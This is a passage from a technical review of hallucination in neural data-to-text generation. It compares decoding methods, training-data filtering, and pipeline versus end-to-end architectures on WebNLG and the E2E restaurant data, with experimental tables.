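Skipping words in training also cleans the references, so the gain does not all come from changing how the decoder behaves. A variant that kept the reweighting in generation but was trained on the full references achieved about a third of the full method's gain in precision on PARENT, an automatic score that compares a text's phrases with both the table and the reference. Another experiment supports the conjecture more directly. Tian and colleagues blanked out the data at random steps while the models were generating text. This changed the predictions of a model with confident decoding more often than those of its baseline, which suggests that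 the model with confident decoding relied more on the data.

Rebuffel and colleagues wanted to recover the fluency that their filtered model had lost. They gave the network three parallel decoders, for content, hallucination and fluency, and combined their outputs as a weighted sum. In training, the weights depend on the label of the current word. In the reference "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", the infobox does not support "Italian", so for that word the content decoder has a weight of 0 and the hallucination decoder 0.5. For supported words, these two weights are swapped. The fluency decoder always has 0.5. The network therefore trains on complete sentences, but the content decoder never learns from unsupported words.

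The user sets the weights at generation time. With 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency, 1.43% of the output words were unsupported. Human raters found 77% of the sentences fully factual, compared with 86% for the filtered model, but they rated nearly all of them fluent, and the sentences covered more of the infobox. Moving another 0.1 of the weight from content to hallucination lowered PARENT precision from 79% to 73%. This drop is the best evidence that the hallucination decoder had learned to add unsupported content, because only the weights changed, not the data or the trained network.

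Both methods require a new network. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, instead corrected an existing model while it was writing. They trained a second model, the critic, to estimate the probability that the text so far matches the data. Write c for the event that it does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token yᵢ, given that the text must stay faithful, is

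P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, x, c) ∝ P(c | y₁…yᵢ, x) × P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, x)

The second factor is the original model's probability, and the first is the critic's. The missing denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it does not affect the choice. In practice Lango and Dušek took logarithms and gave the critic a weight λ:

score(yᵢ) = λ ln P(c | y₁…yᵢ, x) + ln P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, x)

Suppose the original model is given the Wildwood data and the opening "Wildwood is a". It gives "family", as in "family-friendly", a probability of 0.5, and "French" 0.4. The critic puts the probability of a faithful text at 0.05 after "family" and 0.95 after "French". With λ = 0.25, the value Lango and Dušek used on WebNLG, the combined weights are 0.5 × 0.05^0.25 ≈ 0.24 for "family" and 0.4 × 0.95^0.25 ≈ 0.39 for "French", so "French" is chosen. If the original model had instead given "family" 0.8 and "French" 0.15,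 the weights would be 0.38 and 0.15, and the unsupported "family" would be chosen.

The critic was trained on the beginnings of reference texts as faithful examples and on unfaithful examples made by, for instance, replacing the last token with a random one. The generator was BART-base, a pretrained model of modest size, fine-tuned (trained further) on WebNLG. Five annotators compared outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs without knowing which system had written them. Unsupported facts appeared in 40 of the original model's texts and 30 of those written with the basic critic. Omissions fell from 25 to 20. The benefit was larger for longer inputs, with a drop of 20 percentage points for those with five or more triples.

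A rate of 30 texts in 100 with an unsupported fact is still high. The critic scores only the five most probable tokens at each step, so it cannot help when none of them is right. Noisy references also affect the critic, because it learns from them what a faithful text looks like. A critic trained on many pairs like Wildwood's would accept an unsupported remark about children.

More recent experiments suggest that changing the decoding is not enough for larger models. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) tried methods that lower the probability of tokens that a model would favour even without seeing the input. On data-to-text tasks, where the models need heavy fine-tuning, these methods struggled to improve on fine-tuning alone. Duong and colleagues did not rule out decoding methods in general, and work on them continues. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness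 for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a new decoding method with ten others on six models, though it studies generation from external knowledge, not data-to-text specifically.

Duong and colleagues created flawed training examples by having a model write partly from habit. They fine-tuned a large language model on half of the training data and had it write texts for the other half. Each token had a fixed chance of being chosen instead by the original model, which had no access to the data and only continued the sentence. The resulting texts were fluent but contained both contradictions and additions, so a few words written from habit are enough to produce either kind of error. A second round of training then made the reference text more probable relative to the flawed one. On data-to-text and summarisation tasks, including WebNLG and the E2E restaurant dataset, they report gains of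 up to 14% over existing methods on automatic faithfulness scores. GPT-4 and human judges also rated the texts as more faithful. However, the method treats every reference as the good example, so it cannot remove a habit that comes from the references themselves.

### Knowledge from pretraining

A pretrained model can also add a specific fact from its general training. Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a table about a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough, pneumonia and a prescription for antibiotics. Amoxicillin is a plausible guess, because doctors often prescribe it for pneumonia, but a text that names it adds a fact that is not in the table.

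Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, tested the effect of such knowledge by changing the data. They took 70 sets of seven triples about real people from Wikidata, a public database, and made two altered versions of each set with the same structure. The counterfactual version replaced the names, places and dates with other real ones, and the fictional version used invented names. GPT-3.5 wrote a text for each of the 210 sets. It put the first triple into a sentence and then worked in the other six, so the system was not strictly one-stage.

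If the added facts come from what the model has stored, it should add more about real people than about invented ones, since it has nothing stored about them.

| Data | Texts with added information (of 70) | Contradicted facts (of 490) | Omitted facts (of 490) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | 17 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Fictional | 9 | 9 | 13 |

The additions differ in the expected direction, but the difference is so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.80). With only 70 texts of each kind, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The content of the additions suggests that they do not come from stored knowledge. With all three kinds of data, the model repeatedly claimed without support that the person was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent, a stock phrase in obituaries that a model can produce without knowing anything about the person.

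Omissions fell from 13 with fictional data to 2 with real data, a statistically significant difference. Contradictions were nearly twice as common with real data, but the difference was not significant when Axelsson and Skantze compared contradicted facts with correctly stated ones. They labelled the facts themselves because the crowd workers they first asked agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict. Their results suggest that familiar facts are easier for a model to include, but only weakly support the idea that familiarity makes it add more facts.

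Kochelka and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and also found very little difference between real and counterfactual data. Stored facts do sometimes override the input, as when Llama 4 Scout corrected the date of the Battle of White Mountain. The effect is stronger in other tasks. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* that large language models often ignore altered facts and rely entirely on stored knowledge when a question requires several steps of reasoning. Putting a triple into words requires no such reasoning, which may be why false data affects data-to-text generation so much less.

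## How a pipeline divides the work

A pipeline chooses the order of the facts and the sentence breaks before it writes the text, whereas an end-to-end model does so while writing. *Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019) compares a neural version of the traditional pipeline with end-to-end systems built from the same kinds of network.

Each stage needs its own training examples, but WebNLG pairs triples only with finished texts. Castro Ferreira and colleagues therefore used an extended version of the corpus, which also includes the order of the facts in each text, how they are grouped into sentences, and a template of the wording.

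### Five stages

Their example concerns Massimo Drago, an Italian football manager:

- (A.C. Cesena; manager; Massimo Drago)
- (Massimo Drago; club; S.S.D. Potenza Calcio)
- (Massimo Drago; club; Calcio Catania)

The first step is ordering. A network receives the triples as one string and writes a list of predicates in the order the text should follow, in this case club, club, manager. A short program then fetches the matching triples, taking the two that share the predicate "club" in random order.

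Text structuring is this pipeline's name for aggregation. The network receives the ordered triples and returns the list of predicates with sentence markers around them. Here it should put the two clubs in one sentence and the manager's job in another.

Lexicalisation, the choice of words for each predicate, turns the grouped triples into a template. Numbered slots stand for the entities, and verbs appear in their base form with a tag for tense and other grammatical features. Without the tags, the second sentence of the Drago template reads "ENTITY-1 be currently manage ENTITY-4". The numbers follow the order of the triples, so ENTITY-1 is Drago and ENTITY-4 is the club he manages.

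The fourth stage, referring expression generation, fills each entity's slot in the text with a name, a pronoun or a description. A network called NeuralREG generates these from the words before and after the slot. Drago becomes "Massimo Drago" at the start of the text, "his" in the middle of the first sentence and "He" at the start of the second.

Textual realisation finishes the text by correcting the verbs and articles in the template after its names have been filled in. For example, it changes "be currently manage" to "is currently managing". It uses rules taken from the training data, so only four of the five stages are neural.

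The finished text differs slightly from the data. In it, Drago "played for" Potenza and "his own club" was Catania, although the triples use the same predicate for both. Because the program fetches the two triples in random order, the pipeline could just as easily have swapped the clubs.

### Three stages that work on sentences

The pipeline that Kasner and Dušek built passes ordinary English sentences between its stages, so its models never take predicate labels as input. It starts with hand-written templates, like those in the NLI check, for each of WebNLG's 354 predicates and each of the eight restaurant attributes. Some predicates apply to several kinds of subject and need vague wording. For example, the template for "country" uses "is from", which suits a person better than a city and produces the odd phrase "Akron, Ohio is from United States".

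For Andrews County Airport, the templates produce three sentences, giving the elevation, the runway length and the location. The ordering model receives them in arbitrary order and returns them in the order the text should follow. It is a pointer network, which selects items from its input instead of writing new ones, on top of BART-base. The encoder reads all the sentences and produces a vector for each. These vectors form the rows of a matrix E. When the decoder has to fill position j, its state is a vector dⱼ, and the network computes

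Q = dⱼW_Q

K = EW_K

Pⱼ = softmax(QKᵀ / √b)

The network learns the matrices W_Q and W_K in training, and b is the length of the vectors. QKᵀ contains a score for each sentence. Dividing by √b stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. For example, if the scaled scores for the first position were 0.1 for the elevation, 1.0 for the runway and 2.0 for the location (invented numbers), the probabilities would be about 0.10, 0.24 and 0.66, so the location would go first. The network feeds the chosen sentence to the decoder and repeats the calculation for the next position. The actual order was location, runway, elevation.

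The aggregation model is a classifier built on RoBERTa-large, another pretrained model. It receives the ordered sentences with a separator between each adjacent pair and labels every separator 1 or 0. A 1 means the facts on either side belong in different sentences, and a 0 means the next stage should fuse them. In the airport example, the separator after the location got a 1 and the one between the runway and the elevation got a 0.

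Kasner and Dušek call the last stage paragraph compression. A version of BART-base receives the ordered sentences, with a marker wherever the label is 1, and writes the final paragraph. It fuses sentences that have no marker between them, replaces repeated names with pronouns and smooths the templates' stiff phrasing.

None of these models was trained on descriptions of triples. Kasner and Dušek instead made a corpus, WikiFluent, from the first paragraphs of 934,000 English Wikipedia articles. They broke the paragraphs into simple sentences to use as input and kept the original paragraphs as the target output. One model split complex sentences into simpler ones. It had been trained on Wikipedia's edit history, where human editors often break up long sentences. Another model replaced pronouns with the names they stood for, because the templates never produce pronouns.

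Suppose a human-written paragraph reads "Anna Novak was a chemist who taught in Vienna. She retired in 1950." Splitting it gives three sentences, "Anna Novak was a chemist," "Anna Novak taught in Vienna" and "Anna Novak retired in 1950." The ordering model receives these sentences shuffled and learns to restore their original order. For the aggregation model, the label between the first two is 0, because they came from one sentence, and the label before the third is 1. The compression model learns to turn the three sentences back into the human-written paragraph, including the word "She".

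### What each stage rules out

Seven facts can appear in 5,040 different orders, and there are 64 ways to place sentence breaks among them, which makes 322,560 combinations. A one-stage model has to choose one of these while it writes, and it also has to track which facts it has used to avoid omitting or repeating any. In a pipeline, the writing model receives the facts in a fixed sequence, so it can work from left to right and only has to connect adjacent facts.

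A person has decided in the templates what each predicate means, so the model doesn't have to guess the meaning of a label such as "runwayLength". The pointer network can't add a fact to the plan, because it can only select sentences from the input. The boundary labels mark which facts belong in separate sentences. In the five-stage design, the lexicalisation network writes numbered slots instead of names, so it can't replace Drago with another football manager who often appears in the training data.

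Some of these limits are stricter than others. The compression model can deviate from the boundary markers or omit facts. Kasner and Dušek checked 100 outputs from each dataset, all with more than one triple, and found that the model followed the plan in 95% of the WebNLG cases and all of the restaurant cases. The plan also doesn't specify how two facts in the same sentence relate to each other, so the model can merge them incorrectly.

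### How errors cascade

The drawback of a pipeline is that each stage has to work with whatever the previous one produced. Castro Ferreira and colleagues first tested each stage separately, giving it correct input from the extended corpus. The table compares their GRU networks, which read their input one token at a time, with simple baselines. For the first three stages, the baseline picks the most frequent choice in the training data, and for references it always uses the entity's full name. The lexicalisation scores are BLEU, and the others are the share of correct answers.

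| Stage | Baseline, seen domains | Baseline, unseen domains | Network, seen domains | Network, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Text structuring | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Lexicalisation (BLEU) | 45.65 | 39.43 | 49.26 | 23.63 |
| Referring expressions (NeuralREG) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

An order counts as correct only if it matches one that a human writer used for the same triples, so when ordering accuracy is 0.56, some of the other 44% of orders may still be good. *AGGGEN* (Xu, Dušek and colleagues, 2021) compared the three human texts for each of 100 WebNLG inputs. The writers grouped the facts in similar ways, with an average agreement of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they agreed much less on the order, with an average rank correlation of only 0.25.

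The ordering network failed on unseen domains, scoring 0.10 where putting the triples in random order scored 0.35. It has to write out the names of the predicates, and many names in an unseen domain never occurred in training. The lexicalisation network can spell out new names because it splits rare words into smaller pieces, but the ordering network doesn't split them.

Later work supports this explanation. *Plan-then-Generate* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2021) uses a planner that gives each predicate a position number instead of writing its name. The planner's order matched a human order in 74% of cases on seen domains and 70% on unseen ones. A version without pretraining reached 70% and 65%, so pretraining does not account for most of the improvement on unseen domains.

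When the stages run one after another, later stages can't recover a lost fact because they see only the triples that earlier ones passed on. Two of the researchers read the intermediate and final outputs for 75 inputs from all 15 domains, including the unseen ones. With the GRU networks, 77% of the outputs still contained every input predicate after ordering, 73% after structuring and 67% in the final text. Ordering therefore caused 23 of the 33 percentage points lost. About 95% of the outputs that were complete after ordering were still complete after structuring, and about 92% of those became complete texts.

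In one example from an unseen domain, the input gave four facts about the singer Ace Wilder: her background as a solo singer, birthplace, birth year and occupation. The GRU pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter." It left out her background and birth year, the two facts whose predicates did not occur in the training data.

The baseline pipeline only rearranges the triples it receives, and it kept every predicate through ordering and structuring. It lost information only in its clumsy lexicalisation stage, and 75% of its final texts were complete, compared with 67% for the GRU pipeline. For this kind of error, a planner that can only rearrange its input is safer than one that writes a new list, even if the second finds better orders on familiar data.

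Castro Ferreira and colleagues found that NeuralREG, the model that generates references to entities, got only 7% of them right in unseen domains. Before running the full pipeline, they switched to full names for entities the model had not seen in training. Raters judged the GRU pipeline's texts better than those of its end-to-end counterpart on both seen and unseen domains.

Planning is weak in Kasner and Dušek's pipeline. Without training on WebNLG, its ordering model matched a human order in 48% of cases, against 29% for random order. The aggregation model did worse. It labelled 62% of sentence boundaries correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and got every boundary right in only a third of the examples.

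The same aggregation model labelled 93% of boundaries correctly on held-out paragraphs from WikiFluent, compared with 62% on template sentences. Kasner and Dušek describe the two accuracies as comparable, but the difference is large. Sentences split from one longer sentence may contain clues to their origin that template sentences lack. The compression model follows the plan almost every time, so when the aggregation model groups two facts that don't belong together, the final sentence usually joins them.

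In Kasner and Dušek's two-stage version, the compression model receives ordered sentences without fusion markers, so it must also select which ones to fuse. In the one-stage version, the model receives the sentences in random order and must order, fuse and compress them.

### A symbolic plan and a neural writer

*Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) deals with cascading losses by planning without neural networks. Its planner lists every possible plan for a set of triples and picks the one with the highest score. A plan is a sequence of trees, one for each sentence, with entities as nodes and facts as the links between them. Every triple has to appear exactly once, so no plan can omit, repeat or invent a fact.

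The trees also show how the facts connect. In "John lives in London, the capital of England, and works as a bartender", John's home and England's capital form a chain because both facts involve London. John's job is a separate branch from John. A tree therefore contains more information than an ordered list with sentence breaks, because it shows which entity each fact describes.

A plan can also state each fact in either direction. For example, the triple (A.C. Cesena; manager; Massimo Drago) can become "A.C. Cesena is managed by Massimo Drago" or "Massimo Drago manages A.C. Cesena". Even two facts about one person allow 12 plans, and one set of six triples allowed 171,024.

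The score of a plan is the product of four probabilities, which Moryossef and colleagues estimated from the training texts:

score = P(directions) × P(number of reversed facts) × P(sentence sizes) × P(sequence of predicates)

The first factor reflects how often writers reverse a particular predicate. The second is the probability of that many reversals in a text of that length. The third covers how the facts are divided into sentences, such as seven facts in groups of three, two and two. The last is higher when predicates that often follow each other, such as birthplace and birth date, appear in sequence.

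The neural part is an ordinary translation model that turns each tree into a sentence, one at a time, and copies the entity names from the plan. To train it, Moryossef and colleagues had to work out the plan behind each reference text by matching names and sentence breaks. This worked for 76% of the texts, and they left out the rest.

Moryossef then checked 139 outputs from seen domains, containing 440 facts, without knowing which system had written each text. The team compared its pipeline with a strong end-to-end model that it had also built. In the table, a wrong fact connects the right entities by the wrong relation, and an added fact is either invented or repeated.

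| System | Correct | Omitted | Wrong | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 360 | 41 | 39 | 29 |
| Symbolic plan, neural writer | 417 | 6 | 17 | 3 |

Crowd workers found the two systems about equally fluent, although the planned texts repeat full names where a human writer would use a pronoun. This happens because the model writes each sentence separately, without information about whether an earlier one has already introduced the person.

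Planning by rules did not solve the problem of unseen domains. The plans were complete there too, but the text generator, the last stage of the pipeline and now the weakest, often failed to follow them. For the best-scoring sentence plans, its output included all the entities in the plan 98.9% of the time in seen domains but only 66.7% of the time in unseen ones.

Moryossef, Dagan and Goldberg (2019) added a check of the text against the plan in a follow-up paper, *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation*. The text generator produces five candidates for each sentence, and a program compares the sequence of names in each one with the sequence in the plan. If no candidate matches, the system tries another plan. In domains seen in training, 99.8% of sentences had a matching candidate, but only 72.3% did in unseen domains.

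In a manual check of 440 facts from seen domains, the system with this step omitted no facts and added none. It still got 14 facts wrong, compared with 17 without it. This step compares only names, so it can't detect wrong relations, including those caused by merging facts incorrectly.

The exhaustive planner was also slow, taking about 250 seconds for seven triples. A neural network planner took 0.0025 seconds. It builds a plan step by step, choosing only among links that remain in the input, so its plans are still guaranteed to be complete. However, the texts written from them contained 30 wrong facts. Moryossef and colleagues do not explain the increase, but some complete plans may be harder to put into words than others.

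### Planning inside one model

Xu and colleagues wanted to keep the explicit plan without committing to it before the writing starts. Their system, AggGen, learns planning and writing together from pairs of data and text. It treats the text as a series of short segments y₁, y₂, …, each of which expresses a group of one to three facts. The groups, z₁, z₂, …, are hidden, meaning that the training data does not show them. The model gives a plan and a text the joint probability

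P(y, z | x) = ∏ₜ P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, x) × P(yₜ | zₜ, x)

where x is the set of triples. The first factor is the probability that one group of facts follows another, and the second is the probability of the words given the group. In practice the words also depend on the text so far. Training maximises the probability of the reference text summed over all the plans that could have produced it, so nobody has to label the plans.

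For a pub called Blue Spice, AggGen grouped the type of establishment with its suitability for families, and the food with the landmark. The first group became "a family friendly pub" and the second "serving english food near the rainbow vegetarian café". Both phrases are in one sentence, so a segment can be smaller than a sentence.

AggGen uses two masks to prevent some errors. While planning, it removes each predicate from the options after using it, so the plan includes every fact once. While writing a segment, it blocks the text generator's access to triples outside the current group. The generator can still add a fact from patterns learned in training, but it can't take one from the wrong part of the input.

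AggGen also reduces cascading errors, because it compares several plans together with their texts. Suppose plan A has a probability of 0.6 and its best text 0.1, while plan B has 0.3 and its best text 0.4. A pipeline would choose A and produce an awkward text. AggGen multiplies the two probabilities for each plan, gets 0.06 for A and 0.12 for B, and chooses B.

Xu and colleagues tested AggGen on the original E2E restaurant dataset against a Transformer without planning. They also tested two versions of AggGen with part of the planning disabled. One put the facts in random order, and the other gave each fact its own segment. The table gives the slot-error script's results as percentages of all attributes.

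| System | Added | Missing | Wrong value | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no planning | 0.30 | 4.67 | 0.20 | 5.16 |
| AggGen | 0.32 | 1.66 | 0.71 | 2.70 |
| AggGen, random order | 1.65 | 2.99 | 3.01 | 7.65 |
| AggGen, one fact per segment | 8.74 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 10.11 |

Planning halved the errors, but only by reducing omissions. Additions stayed level and wrong values became more common. The last two rows probably exaggerate the benefit of planning, because the generator had to follow plans unlike those it was trained on. With one fact per segment, for instance, AggGen described a restaurant as near the Portland Arms when the data listed it as near All Bar One.

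AggGen still made fewer errors than the Transformer when both were trained and tested on the cleaned version of the dataset, with error rates of 4.21% and 9.02%. But TGen, which has no planning stage, had an error rate of 0.87% on the same data.

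## Experiments in which planning stages reduced hallucination

AggGen's planning reduced omissions but left additions unchanged, whereas other experiments found that separate stages cut additions sharply. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) identifies five studies that compared neural pipelines with end-to-end systems, and concludes that the pipelines improved fluency and fidelity to the data. Two comparisons, from 2019 and 2022, are detailed enough to show where such an improvement comes from.

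These experiments tested an earlier generation of systems. Castro Ferreira and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, and Kasner and Dušek used BART-base, a small model by 2026 standards. Researchers have since tried larger pretrained models both in pipelines, as in *Pipeline Neural Data-to-text with Large Language Models* (Osuji, Timoney and colleagues, 2024), and without them. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) found that models prompted in one step contradicted and omitted triples less often than models fine-tuned for the task.

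### Networks trained from scratch, 2019

Castro Ferreira and colleagues built an end-to-end system and a pipeline, each in a GRU and a Transformer version. The end-to-end systems received the triples as one string and generated the text directly, while the pipelines went through five stages, from ordering to textual realisation. Both designs used the same software and WebNLG texts, but the pipelines had an advantage because the extended corpus gave them training examples for each stage.

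The two researchers read the outputs for 75 inputs without knowing which system had written each text. They noted missing facts and facts that the input did not contain. The table gives their findings next to BLEU scores for the whole test set. It includes two other systems for comparison. The random pipeline randomly chooses the order, the sentence breaks and a matching template. Melbourne is a neural system that had the best automatic scores in the 2017 WebNLG contest.

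| System | BLEU, seen domains | BLEU, unseen domains | Texts with every input fact | Texts with content beyond the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU pipeline | 55.75 | 38.55 | 67% | 1% |
| GRU end-to-end | 57.20 | 6.25 | 47% | 41% |
| Transformer pipeline | 56.35 | 38.92 | 68% | 8% |
| Transformer end-to-end | 50.79 | 5.88 | 39% | 53% |
| Random pipeline | 41.72 | 41.51 | 43% | 5% |
| Melbourne | 54.52 | 33.27 | 73% | 19% |
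| Human texts | – | – | 99% | 12% |

Of 75 texts from each system, 1 from the GRU pipeline and 31 from the end-to-end GRU contained information that was not in the input. For the Transformers, the counts were 6 for the pipeline and 40 for the end-to-end system. Differences this large are not an accident of a small sample. The two readers' agreement averaged 0.67 across everything they judged, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but there is no separate figure for added information.

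Judging by their BLEU scores, the end-to-end systems seem to have gone wrong on unseen domains. On seen domains, the GRU end-to-end system had the best score in the table. On unseen domains, both end-to-end systems scored about 6, against about 39 for the neural pipelines, and a score of 6 means the text has almost nothing in common with the references. ADAPT, another end-to-end system, had a similar drop in the 2017 contest, scoring 60.59 on seen domains and 10.53 on unseen ones.

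The outputs for the singer Ace Wilder, whose four input facts come from an unseen domain, illustrate such a score. The GRU pipeline kept her birthplace and occupation and dropped the other two facts. The Transformer pipeline did the same, in worse English: "Ace Wilder (born in Sweden) was Songwriter." The end-to-end Transformer wrote "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." None of that is in the input, though it is true of the real Elliot See, a test pilot and astronaut. Astronauts are one of WebNLG's training categories, so the network had probably memorised a sentence about him. The end-to-end GRU network also wrote about a test pilot, "born in Willington, who was born in New York", and finished with "The construction of the city is produced in Mandesh."

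The pipelines' numbered slots make this mistake much less likely. An end-to-end network has to generate the name "Ace Wilder", and when the input is unlike anything in training, it may fall back on sentences from its training data. Dušek and colleagues point to a similar pattern in image captioning, where systems hallucinate more when test pictures combine objects in new ways.

It is less clear that planning caused the reduction in hallucination. The random pipeline does no sensible planning, yet only 5% of its texts went beyond the input. It uses templates taken from training texts and skips any fact for which it has none, so it omits many facts but rarely adds any. It even had the best BLEU score on unseen domains. Melbourne has no planning stage, but it replaces names with general tags that a later step fills in, and it splits predicate labels into ordinary words, so that "floorArea" becomes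 "floor area". It scored 33 BLEU on unseen domains, much closer to the pipelines' 39 than to the end-to-end systems' 6. It still went beyond the input in 14 of the 75 texts, against 1 and 6 for the neural pipelines, so something in the pipelines helped further. But a large part of the reduction seems to come from not having the network generate names itself.

The sample also mixes seen and unseen domains, and the counts of texts with added content don't separate the two. If the 15 domains had equal shares of the sample, about 25 of the 75 inputs came from the five unseen ones. Even if every end-to-end text about those 25 inputs added content, at least 6 of the GRU system's other 50 texts must have done so too, and at least 15 of the Transformer's. Six in 50 is 12%, the same rate as for the human texts. These counts therefore don't show whether the end-to-end GRU system hallucinated unusually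 often on seen domains.

Moryossef and colleagues provide better evidence for familiar data, since their manual check covered only seen domains. Their planned system added far fewer unsupported facts than the end-to-end one, although the two had almost the same BLEU score on the whole test set. They argue that seen domains are the more relevant test because the developers of any practical system could supply a few phrasings for each relation of interest. If so, the drop to a BLEU score of 6 is a poor guide to how systems perform in use. The argument is reasonable for a weather service with thirty predicates, but weaker for a database like DBpedia, where new predicates keep appearing.

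### What the raters thought

Castro Ferreira and colleagues also asked 35 crowd workers to rate texts for 223 inputs, on a scale from 1 to 7, for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the data. Each input had nine texts, including one written by a human, for a total of 2,007. Each worker rated 60, so most texts had a single rating, and only averages over many texts are informative.

With GRU networks, the pipeline was rated significantly higher on meaning than the end-to-end system, scoring 5.48 against 5.21 on seen domains and 4.67 against 3.03 on unseen ones. With Transformers, the pipeline had no clear advantage. It scored 5.49 against 5.15 on seen domains, but the difference was not significant. On unseen domains it was, if anything, slightly behind on meaning, at 3.64 against 3.81, and it was also slightly behind on fluency.

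These ratings are hard to reconcile with the count of added facts, where the Transformer pipeline did far better. The wording of the question may explain the conflict. Workers judged whether a text clearly expressed the data, and a text that omits half the facts, like the one about Ace Wilder, also fails that test. The pipeline perhaps added fewer facts but omitted more. A user who minds omissions less than false statements would still prefer it, but the ratings do not measure that preference.

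Nine of the 75 human-written reference texts (12%) also went beyond the input, compared with one text from the GRU pipeline. Raters still gave the human texts the highest average score for meaning, 5.74, so some additions evidently do readers no harm, though the count includes them alongside errors like the test pilot. A network that only imitates its references should not add content much more often than they do, but the end-to-end systems did so at rates of 41% and 53%. Noise in the references therefore can't account for most of these systems' additions, and failure on unfamiliar input is a more likely cause.

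UPF-FORGe, a pipeline made entirely of rules, did best on unseen domains. It had received the highest human ratings in the 2017 contest, and here it added no information in the 75 texts and expressed every fact in 91% of them. However, its developers had written rules for both the seen and unseen domains, so the unseen domains were not really new to it.

### The same model with one, two or three stages, 2022

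Kasner and Dušek handled unseen predicates in a similar way, with hand-written templates even for those that occur only in the test data. Their comparison is better controlled than the one from 2019, because BART-base generates the final text in every version and only the preparation differs. The two-stage version omits the fusion marks, and the one-stage version omits both the fusion marks and the ordering.

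Kasner and Dušek trained each version on two variants of WikiFluent, their Wikipedia corpus. The software that produced its simple sentences makes mistakes. For example, if the splitting model reduced a sentence in the invented paragraph about Anna Novak, the chemist who taught in Vienna, to "Anna Novak taught", the pair would train BART-base to add Vienna when the input doesn't mention it. To remove such pairs, they applied their NLI check to the corpus, which cut it from 934,000 pairs to 714,000.

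They then read 100 outputs from each of the six versions on each dataset and counted the errors. The table leaves out incorrect fact merging, which stayed common on WebNLG in all six.

| Training corpus | Stages | WebNLG: hallucinations | WebNLG: repetitions | Restaurants: hallucinations | Restaurants: repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 28 | 10 | 17 | 79 |
| Full | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
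| Full | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered | 1 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 41 |
| Filtered | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from ordering the facts beforehand. With the full corpus, this reduced hallucinations from 28 to 8 on WebNLG and from 17 to 1 on the restaurant data. Marking the sentence breaks as well reduced them further, to 3 and 0. The drop from 8 to 3 could be due to chance. If two versions were equally prone to error and errors fell at random, 11 hallucinations would split at least that unevenly about 23% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 28 and 8 would occur about once in 800 times.

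Kasner and Dušek ran an automatic NLI check on the whole WebNLG test set. With the full training corpus, it found hallucination in 20% of the one-stage outputs, 13% of the two-stage outputs and 15% of the three-stage outputs. With the filtered corpus, the rate was 10% for two stages and 7% for three. They conclude that a separate aggregation model may not be necessary, though it does let a person control the sentence breaks.

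On WebNLG, filtering the corpus alone reduced the hand count for the one-stage model from 28 to 8, as did adding an ordering stage alone. The rate measured by the NLI check also fell after filtering, from 20% to 9%. This is weaker evidence than the hand counts, because the filter and the check rely on the same kind of NLI model, so a corpus cleaned by one will tend to score well on the other. After filtering, adding stages reduced the WebNLG hand count only from 8 to 5 and then to 2, and that entire drop could be due to chance.

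On the restaurant data, by contrast, filtering only reduced hallucinations from 17 to 11 and left 41 repetitions, while ordering removed nearly all of both. Restaurant inputs average about four facts, against three in WebNLG, and the facts all concern the same restaurant, so a model given them in shuffled order has more to keep track of. Cleaner training text doesn't help much with that. For a restaurant called The Cricketers, the one-stage model wrote that it serves Chinese food, moved on to families and prices, and then added "It serves Chinese food near All Bar One." The three-stage version combined the food and the landmark in its first sentence and did not mention them again. Klubička and Kelleher's recount of the repetitions gave higher totals, but the one-stage model was still just as clearly worse.

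Filtering the training data may increase omissions. By the NLI check, the three-stage version left out 5% of the facts on WebNLG when trained on the full corpus and 15% when trained on the filtered one. Hand counts found 2 omissions per 100 outputs in both cases. Since a WebNLG input has about three facts, a 15% rate would mean about 45 omissions per 100 outputs, so one of the two methods is badly wrong. It is probably the NLI check, because readers easily notice a missing fact.

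### What the 2022 counts can bear

Each count comes from one sample of 100 outputs, and Kasner and Dušek do not report how much the results vary between training runs. A second run of the same version might change its count by as much as the difference between two neighbouring rows of the table.

The templates account for much of the pipeline's performance. Printing the template sentences one after another, with no neural model, gives stiff text that is faithful by construction. Kasner and Dušek included this as a baseline, and it scored 37 BLEU on WebNLG, against about 43 for the three-stage pipeline. Every hallucination in the table therefore entered when a neural model rewrote text that was already correct. The experiment measures how many errors this rewriting introduces, and it shows that a model introduces fewer when it gets the sentences in a sensible order. A system that has to interpret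 raw predicate labels can also make errors at that step.

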